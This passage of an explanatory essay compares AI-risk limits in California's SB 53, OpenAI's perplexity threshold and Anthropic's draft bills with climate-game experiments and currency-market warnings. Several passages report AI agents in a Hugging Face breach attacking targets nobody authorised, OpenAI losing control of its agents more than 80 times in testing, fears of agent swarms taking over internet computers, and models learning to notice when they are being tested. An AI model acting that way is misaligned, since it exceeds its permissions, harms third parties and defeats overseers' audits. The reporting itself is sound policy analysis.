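OpenAI's reading also required a judgement about whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A prosecutor would have had to prove which reading was right and, if it was OpenAI's, also prove that the model had an ability nobody could measure reliably.

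The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It announced no case about the release in the months that followed. The office may have been investigating confidentially, may have concluded that OpenAI was right, or may have doubted that it could win. In each case, OpenAI kept the model on sale and paid nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and to be honest about it.

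### A lawsuit under older laws

The Hugging Face breach was far more serious, but it did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Part of the reason is that the law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents at Hugging Face broke into computers without hurting anyone. A company can therefore escape a law's requirements as easily when the definition is precise as when it is vague.

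On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. The amendment would have covered the breach, but the legislative session was about to end, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in this way if the amendment failed.

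California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were secure, broke its own internal policies, and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

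This resembles a claim under SB 53 because it also holds a company to what it said. But the older laws let the state use everything OpenAI told the public, including blog posts, and Bonta does not have to show that a model crossed a defined threshold. Engadget reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, secure testing environments and monitoring systems. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

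In response to the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The state says the company otherwise handed over little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards well before the suit, so the suit can't have caused those steps, though it could affect how long the safeguards last.

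### Would a company write a vaguer promise?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework can reduce the risk by following the framework more carefully or by writing a vaguer one that is harder to break. If a precise promise were 50 percentage points more likely than a vague one to lead to the maximum fine, the vague promise would save a company an expected $500,000 per violation in California, which is tiny for a frontier developer. Under the European maximum, it would save a company with a turnover of €20 billion an expected €300 million.

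Companies therefore have much more reason to be vague in Europe than in California. But the European Code requires measurable tiers, and the AI Office can question whether a company's criteria are adequate. California's attorney general mostly has to enforce the framework as the company wrote it. The state's small fine gives companies little reason to rewrite their policies or to obey them, and a public investigation or a lawsuit probably worries them more.

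The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is stronger. OpenAI wrote the disputed wording in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53, so it didn't choose that wording to get around the law. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and two weeks after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint became public. That timing fits the theory that companies avoid firm promises when the law can hold them to those promises. But Anthropic cited competition as its reason, and other developers had weakened their pledges too.

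OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 suggests that a company can respond more subtly, by keeping one document for its legal duties and another for its wider ambitions, and promising less in the first. Researchers could test for this by scoring frameworks from before and after January 2026 on the criteria Stelling and colleagues used. If legal force makes promises vaguer, scores should have fallen more on commitments that a prosecutor could enforce than on general principles.

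There is also some evidence that such laws can make developers more cautious. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of its framework for Astra when California could penalize it for misrepresenting its compliance, though the recent Hugging Face breach may explain that choice just as well.

### A federal line at 50 casualties or $1 billion

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give the government, rather than developers, the final decision on whether to block a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

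Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the bill's enforcement procedure. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority.

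The numbers in this draft measure harm, and they closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A judge would still have to decide what "foreseeable" and "imminent" mean for a model that has not yet hurt anyone. If evaluators thought a model had a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people within a year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, twice the draft's limit, but a judge could reasonably find that a 1% chance is not an imminent danger. The draft does not seem to set a probability, as aviation regulators do.

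The bar is high in practice, since no incident in 2026 came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department's June export controls on Fable 5 would probably have failed under these rules, to Anthropic's benefit, because officials acted on a reported jailbreak, gave no detailed reasons and did not go to court. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so it could replace parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws with federal versions.

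OpenAI's federal proposal would give the government less power over a model's release. The government would have to evaluate the model beforehand, but Khan notes that the evaluator could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. She also finds that the proposal never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* describes two rival proposals in Congress: the House's FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, and a Senate draft on catastrophic risks by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

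## Shared limits among rivals and states

A federal law would bind American developers, but a company in another country could carry on as before. Developers and governments can try to solve this problem by agreeing on a shared limit that each keeps only if the others do. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether groups can cooperate this way when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and the results are discouraging for vague limits.

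### Ten players and a danger point

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's 2012 paper *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports an experiment designed with climate change in mind. Students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on chips, which counted towards a common effort, and another €20 at risk. A student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips in total, every member lost €15 of the €20.

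Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

In the simplest version, the players knew that they needed 150 chips and that each of them would lose €15 if they fell short. In another, the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the players knew the loss but not the danger point, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last version, both were uncertain.

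Of the 20 groups that knew the danger point, 18 avoided the loss. Half of these groups did not know how large the loss would be, but this made little difference. Of the 20 groups that did not know the danger point, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of losing.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the group needs 150 chips and shares the effort equally, each player buys 15 chips for €6, which is less than even the smallest possible loss of €10. A player who buys one chip fewer while everyone else buys 15 saves €1 but causes a loss of €15. Nobody gains by falling short, so the players only have to trust each other to do their part. Making the loss uncertain barely changes this calculation if the average is still €15.

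When the danger point may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. Every chip also pays that player 5 cents, so the player gets 20 cents for spending €1. The ten players together get €2, so the group would do best to keep buying, but each player does better by leaving it to the others, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

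The players in these groups still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they had proposed and bought less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agree on a climate goal and then act as if they did not see the danger.

### How narrow the range must be

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up of 2014, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, varied the width of the range. The payoffs of the original game show roughly where behaviour should change:

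| Where the danger point may lie | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | What it is worth to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 (the last chip needed) | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

A player has a selfish reason to buy the last chips only if each is worth more than the €1 it costs. For a range of width *R*, that requires 15/*R* + 0.05 to be greater than 1, so *R* must be less than about 16 chips. The players would need to know that the danger point lies within about 5% of 150.

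The experiment found a similar dividing line, with groups often avoiding the loss when the range was narrow enough but almost always failing when it was wider. Reducing the uncertainty only partly may therefore achieve very little. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 125–175 would halve the uncertainty, but a €1 chip would still be worth only 35 cents to its buyer.

Moderate vagueness had the opposite effect in the earlier worked example, where a lone developer stopped sooner when it did not know exactly where the line was. That developer bore the whole penalty itself, whereas in a group most of the benefit of one member's caution goes to the others.

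### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, but left governments to choose the lines. The call's organizers offered examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning systems that can copy themselves without human control.

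The idea of a red line comes partly from arms control. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A landmine is easy to recognise, and a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would also cover a clearly defined act, though outsiders could hardly inspect a nuclear command system. But a ban on self-copying AI concerns what a system can do, so governments would first have to agree on a test and a failing score.

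Governments have done little in response. Two days after Ressa's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI a month before the call, but neither can impose a limit. In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but it does not forbid anything.

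In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, there was no sign of the agreement the signatories wanted. The two leading AI powers came closest to a shared red line in November 2024, before the call, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement probably didn't require either country to give anything up, since neither was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine.

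### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 addresses developers and starts from a measurement. Suppose a text has *N* tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. The log-perplexity is then

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Raising *e* to this score gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

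The following table combines Pachocki's published values with the perplexities and probabilities they imply, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
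| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reported) | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki said the company began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another once it moved to a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

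Pachocki wants a limit soon because he thinks AI could produce many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with them. He also expects existing alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

His proposal includes a scale, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. Developers could pass the limit after reaching a safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist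 Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. It also contains no penalty, and if developers agreed on a limit of 0.70 and one of them passed it by reaching 0.69, the others might never find out.

OpenAI gave a little more detail on 30 November. It said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also accepted that interpreting any shared standard would take "some degree of judgment".

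### What a perplexity limit would miss

Even a precise limit on perplexity could be a poor limit on danger. According to Mint, Pachocki himself says that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. The second problem would be especially awkward for an agreement, because as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. An error of a hundredth in the limit could therefore matter more and more.

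OpenAI's own chart shows that perplexity can miss much of the progress in its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. The score began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the limit would have worked better in 2026.

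The chart may also be unreliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that its shape could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

Several people at METR welcomed the publication. One, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power. Developers are learning to train stronger models with the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone allows increasingly capable models. A perplexity limit would at least capture pretraining gains from better methods.

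OpenAI's competitors have been less enthusiastic. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. The DeepMind point has little to do with pacing, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Microsoft's point is a serious problem for any agreement, because two companies could keep to the same number while their models differed widely in ability. Neither comment shows whether the company behind it would accept a common limit with a better measure. Kaplan responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve, but he doubted that pretraining loss was a sound basis for a limit.

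The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal when OpenAI made it. Altman has tried to connect it to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised to work on standards and best practices. The Accord gives the companies a forum to negotiate but doesn't oblige them to reach an agreement.

### Amodei's case for a power to block

In September, two months before Pachocki's post, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the breach at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels would let researchers greatly reduce the risk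 of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan began with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic agreed to accept. He called them key to checking any promise about pacing and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei did not propose a number for the permitted rate. He admitted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

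The November essay relies much more on the state. Amodei wants legislation with five parts, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use under a clear procedure.
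- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Models at a certain capability level would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block those that did not.

Most of these limits are vague. Amodei does not define unacceptable risk, the capability level or the standards for that level. He gives a number for the waiting period, but the period applies only when a model's abilities have increased "substantially". Unlike OpenAI, he specifies who would check a developer's claims and who could stop the developer, so a developer that disagreed with an agency about the meaning of "unacceptable" could not act on its own interpretation.

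This power is much broader than the one in the draft bill that Anthropic had already sent to Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the bill, officials would have to persuade a judge that there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agency that could block training whenever safeguards lagged behind capabilities could act much earlier. Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may think the draft is the most that Congress would pass.

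The waiting period comes closest to a limit a company could follow without further guidance. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Anthropic has a good reason to choose a shorter period for itself, since its rivals don't have to wait at all.

### Reactions to Amodei's plan

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would allow it to be more careful. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the prospects for legislation could improve in January 2027, when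 Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist.

Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" (reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Casar's phrase is a red line in the strict sense, but someone would still have to decide when a model is too powerful to control, ideally before a company builds it. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely.

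thezvi makes a more practical criticism of the checks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports risk reports and audits but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that companies would again write one document for the law and another for themselves. He also reports that the embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, even companies that want to show they are keeping a limit may reveal less than their rivals would need to see.

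### From ten students to a few companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI developers. The comparison is reasonable, but competition between AI companies differs from the game played in laboratory experiments. Some of the differences make cooperation easier for the companies, and others make it harder.

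Only the total number of chips counted in the game, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. With AI, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, however cautious the others are. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei makes this argument against relying on voluntary promises. If five developers each had a 90% chance of keeping to a limit, independently of one another, the chance that all five would do so is about 59%.

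The students also knew that a danger point existed and that missing it would cost them money. Developers disagree about whether there is such a point nearby. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that a catastrophic ability lies between 0.76 and 0.68 on OpenAI's scale, with every point in that range equally likely. Each improvement of 0.01 then adds 1.25 percentage points of risk. Even if the company expected a catastrophe to destroy it, it would go ahead whenever the improvement promised to raise its value by more than about 1.25%, because its calculation would leave out the harm to everyone else.

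Competition makes restraint harder still, because a developer that holds back can lose customers to its rivals. The students who bought chips faced no such risk. A common limit would also burden developers unevenly. If they agreed on a limit of 0.70, a company at 0.72 would soon have to stop, while a company at 0.85 could keep improving and catch up. The leader would have the most to lose, although it might accept the limit if it believed its rivals were about to overtake it.

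However, a handful of companies should find it easier to reach an agreement than ten strangers who play a game once, because they deal with each other for years and each can resume training if another breaks its word. Their employees may also push for restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The statement did not commit their companies to slowing down.

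Developers can also agree on an exact limit without knowing where the danger lies, although the students could not make such an agreement binding. Choosing 0.70 would remove disputes over where to stop, once the companies had found a way to compare their scores. But the number alone would not make 0.69 much more dangerous than 0.70, so each company would still be tempted to go slightly further. Someone has to penalize companies that cross the limit. In the laboratory game, a fine of €1 for every chip a player failed to buy would have made buying worthwhile however wide the range was. A government that could block a model could have the same effect on developers, provided it could measure the model reliably.

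Without government involvement, companies may not be legally free to agree on shared limits. American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. According to an article in Lawfare, this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A joint promise to hold back a profitable product looks much like the agreements to restrict supply that antitrust law exists to prevent, so a company has reason to ask for legal protection before making one.

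## Official warnings in currency markets

Governments and central banks regularly warn currency traders that an exchange rate has moved too far or too fast, usually without naming a rate they would defend. A finance minister can issue such a warning alone, whereas a joint limit on AI would need every developer's agreement. Economists can measure the effect of these warnings, known as verbal intervention, unusually well because currencies trade day and night and every trade produces a price.

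Many authorities have come to prefer public statements over buying or selling currency themselves. *Effects of Oral Intervention on Fluctuations in Exchange Rates* (2013) notes that Japan did not trade to influence the yen between 2005 and August 2010.

### How a remark can move a price

Traders may learn about future policy from an official's remark. If a central banker complains that the currency is weak, traders may expect higher interest rates, which attract money from abroad, and buy the currency before rates rise. Jansen and de Haan (2005) point out in *Were verbal efforts to support the euro effective?* that this works only if traders find the speaker credible.

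An official's remark can also be a threat to buy or sell currency. Suppose a trader expects to gain 0.3% in a week by betting against the yen, but would lose 4% if Japan suddenly bought yen. If the trader thinks the chance of a purchase is 5%, the expected loss is 0.2% and the bet is worthwhile. A warning that doubles that estimate to 10% raises the expected loss to 0.4%, which is more than the expected gain. The trader then closes the bet by buying yen, and the yen rises without the government spending anything. If Japan doesn't buy yen, the trader's estimate will probably drift back to 5%, and the trader will bet against the yen again.

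Officials can make the threat implicitly. New Zealand's central bank called the country's currency overvalued in its regular policy statements without explicitly threatening to trade, but traders knew it could sell the currency (Besuyen, Coupé and Das, 2021, *Effectiveness of Foreign Exchange Interventions*).

Finally, an official remark can help traders coordinate. Many may think a currency is too cheap, but none wants to buy while the others are still selling. If they believe the central bank knows what the currency is worth, they can all take its statement as a signal to start buying.

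None of this requires a stated level. A threat may even work better without one, because a trader who knew that Japan would act at 160 yen per dollar could safely bet against the yen at 158. But traders will discount a warning that commits the official to nothing.

### Effects over minutes, hours and weeks

The most favourable results come from Fratzscher (2008), *Oral Interventions Versus Actual Interventions in Fx Markets*. He grouped statements and trades that came close together into single events, then checked whether the euro-dollar and dollar-yen rates moved as the authorities wanted. Both statements and trades were highly successful over the short to medium run. Their success had little to do with interest-rate policy, so he concluded they work mainly by coordinating traders.

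Jansen and de Haan studied much shorter periods and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The euro fell sharply against the dollar in its first years, and European central bankers kept saying that it would recover. Jansen and de Haan found 203 such statements on the Bloomberg news service between January 1999 and May 2002. To isolate the effect of the statements, they dropped those made at weekends, on days when the European Central Bank (ECB) held policy meetings and on days when officials traded currencies, which left 146. They then checked whether the euro had risen more than half the time after five minutes, ten minutes and so on, up to three hours.

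Fifteen minutes after the report, the euro was up in only 66 of the 146 cases. Flipping a coin 146 times would give more than 66 heads 86% of the time. The 67 statements that Bloomberg put in the headline did better, but this advantage disappeared after about two hours. When several officials spoke on the same day, the euro rose in only 35 to 40% of cases over the following hour. Statements also did worse when officials discussed the euro but not growth, inflation or other policy matters. Remarks from the ECB's own board worked no better than those from heads of national central banks.

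The coin test counts a tiny rise the same as a large one. Comazzi, Domenech Palacios and colleagues (2025), in *ECB Exchange Rate Communication*, measured how far the euro moved during 217 ECB press conferences, after allowing for interest-rate news and American economic data. Each mention in the prepared statement that favoured a stronger euro raised the currency by about 0.11% during the press conference, or roughly a tenth of a cent on a euro worth $1.10. By their estimates, a surprise of 0.015 percentage points in interest rates would have the same effect. Mentions that favoured a weaker euro had no clear effect, and neither did the president's answers to journalists. The effect of the prepared statements did not last in weekly data.

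Those results provide less evidence about warnings than the number of press conferences suggests. The prepared statements mentioned the exchange rate 98 times, but only six mentions expressed concern about its level, direction or volatility. Most of the others explained how it affected inflation and the economy, which gave traders little reason to hear a threat.

Events in New Zealand in 2014 allow a direct comparison of a currency sale, a routine warning and an unexpected warning. In August, the central bank secretly sold NZ$530 million over three days. On 11 September, it called the exchange rate "unjustified and unsustainable" in a regular policy statement. It had used similar terms in every such statement since October 2013. Two weeks later, the governor unexpectedly repeated the point in a speech and linked it to whether the bank could intervene. Besuyen and colleagues compared the New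 Zealand dollar with a weighted basket of other currencies that had moved almost identically beforehand. The secret sale and the routine statement made no measurable difference. The speech briefly lowered the currency by 1.12%, about ten times the effect of a supportive ECB mention.

Three events in one country can't settle the question, but they are consistent with the idea that a warning works by changing what traders expect. The sale was secret and the policy statement contained nothing new, so neither gave traders a reason to change their expectations.

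Australia's central bank may have had more success. Germaschewski, Horvath and Zhong (2019), in *Oral Interventions in the Exchange Rate Market*, built an index of how strongly the bank's speeches and policy statements favoured a weaker Australian dollar. They used a statistical model that lets the index, the currency and the wider economy affect one another. An unexpected rise in the index was followed by a significantly weaker currency and higher output.

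In *Does Verbal Intervention Work in FX Markets?* (2021), the trade journalist Colin Lambert suspects a coincidence, noting that the Reserve Bank of Australia also wanted a lower Australian dollar in 2010 and 2011, while the currency climbed to almost US$1.10. The bank was also cautious about its own record. After running simple regressions on its past trades for *Foreign Exchange Market Intervention* (2011), it concluded that the results mainly showed the limits of such exercises.

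### Words and money together

The broadest study, *When is foreign exchange intervention effective?* (Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues, 2018), covers central banks' currency trades, which officials often backed with statements. It uses daily records for 33 central banks between 1995 and 2011, most of them unpublished. Where currencies floated freely, the exchange rate moved in the intended direction in 61% of trading episodes, compared with 48% of imaginary episodes that the researchers placed on days when the central bank did not trade.

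A central bank could raise its chance of success to about 80% by trading very large amounts, in the direction the market was already moving and towards the currency's three-year average. The researchers give the example of trading 0.4% of a country's yearly output per day, about 20 times the average for countries with floating currencies. At the average size, the amount traded adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success.

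Statements in support of a trade added about 9 percentage points in calm markets and 22 in turbulent ones. They helped most where the central bank had not announced its exchange-rate policy in advance, so statements seem to matter more when traders are unsure what the authorities will do. But Fratzscher and colleagues found only about 20 statements made without a trade, too few to analyse. They also had very few trades without a statement for comparison. Among countries with floating currencies, officials made statements in all but about three of the 95 episodes (97%).

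### Why officials can look successful by waiting

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Jansen and de Haan excluded days with official trades, while Fratzscher and colleagues studied almost only those days. Fratzscher's earlier work included the yen, which Japan's government had often traded, so a warning from Tokyo may have implied a threat to trade that a warning from Frankfurt did not. The studies also measured effects over different lengths of time, and a remark that changed traders' minds slowly over two weeks would look ineffective after 15 minutes.

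The timing of warnings creates a harder problem, because officials speak when a currency has already moved a long way, and currencies sometimes recover without help. Suppose a currency is 10% undervalued and such gaps usually halve within a month. An official who issues a warning will usually see the currency recover by about 5% that month, even if every trader ignores the warning. Comazzi and colleagues show that the ECB was indeed more likely to mention the exchange rate after the euro had moved further from its estimated equilibrium.

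The bias can also make warnings look less effective than they are. If a warning slows a currency's fall from 4% a week to 2%, a study that counts only rises as successes will record a failure. Nispi Landi raises a similar problem in *When is FX intervention effective?* when discussing the 33-country study. Central banks trade most heavily when market pressure against them is strongest, so large trades can look less effective than they are.

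Fratzscher and colleagues tried to correct for this. They matched each trading episode with a time when the same currency was similarly far from its average and had recently moved by a similar amount, but its central bank had not traded. For floating currencies, the correction changed their two measures in opposite directions:

| What counts as success | Advantage over randomly chosen days | Advantage over similar days |
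|---|---|---|
| The rate moves in the intended direction | 13 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| The rate moves less than it did in the week before | 48 percentage points | 33 percentage points |

Central banks apparently traded when the market was hard to reverse but would have calmed down somewhat without them. This timing would make their trades look less effective at reversing the market and more effective at calming it than they were, and the same biases probably affect studies of warnings.

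A window of a few minutes avoids much of the problem, since the starting price already reflects the earlier fall. But it can miss part of the reaction, because traders may hear a remark before the news service reports it. Jansen and de Haan found that most of the movement came in the hour before Bloomberg's report, which they could not fully explain.

The New Zealand method, which compares a currency with others that normally move with it, is probably the best of these designs. Its results and those of the two ECB studies suggest that words alone have small, brief effects, and do little unless they surprise traders. The longer-lasting success reported in Fratzscher's early work is less certain, because a series of warnings that ends when the currency recovers will look effective whatever caused the recovery.

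Lambert's example is Eisuke Sakakibara, a Japanese finance official in the 1990s whom traders called "Mr Yen". He earned the name in 1998, when the yen recovered from more than 140 per dollar to 110 within weeks. But he had started warning about the yen's weakness when the rate was still around 110. A trader who bought yen after his first warning would have lost about a fifth of the money by the time the rate reached 140. As Lambert remembers it, the recovery began when the United States unexpectedly joined Japan in buying yen.

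### Japan's warnings since 2022

The yen has been weak again since 2022, mainly because interest rates are much higher in the United States than in Japan. Japanese officials respond with familiar phrases. They first say they are watching the market, then call its movements rapid or one-sided, and finally promise decisive action.

Japanese officials don't say what exchange rate would make them intervene. According to The Business Times' *Japan’s yen defence faces scrutiny as intervention bar rises* (2026), they have long maintained that the speed and disorderliness of a movement matter more than the exchange rate itself. Traders have had to infer the level from past purchases, and it has changed. Japan bought yen at about 146 per dollar in September 2022 and almost 152 that October, then at about 160 in April 2024 and nearly 162 that July. It spent about ¥9 trillion in 2022 and ¥15 trillion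 in 2024.

In spring 2026, Japan spent a then-record amount to support the yen around the Golden Week holidays. The effect was short-lived, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Япония провела рекордную валютную интервенцию на $50,4 млрд* (2026). By late July, the yen was at its weakest in about 40 years, and the government spent ¥15.4 trillion (about $96 billion) over three trading days. The Finance Ministry released the daily amounts in November, according to Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026).

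| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Yen per dollar (higher means a weaker yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Japan bought a record ¥7.98 trillion | Almost 164 shortly before |
| 31 July | Japan bought ¥5.55 trillion, and the United States also bought yen | |
| 3 August | Japan bought ¥1.87 trillion | Just above 155 |
| 8 September | | Between 152 and 153 |
| 12 November | The top currency official called the yen's fall "too rapid" | About 159.5 |
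| 13 November | The finance minister spoke of "sharp, one-sided movements" | Just above 160 overnight |
| 3 December | The government still said it was ready to act boldly | Above 160 |

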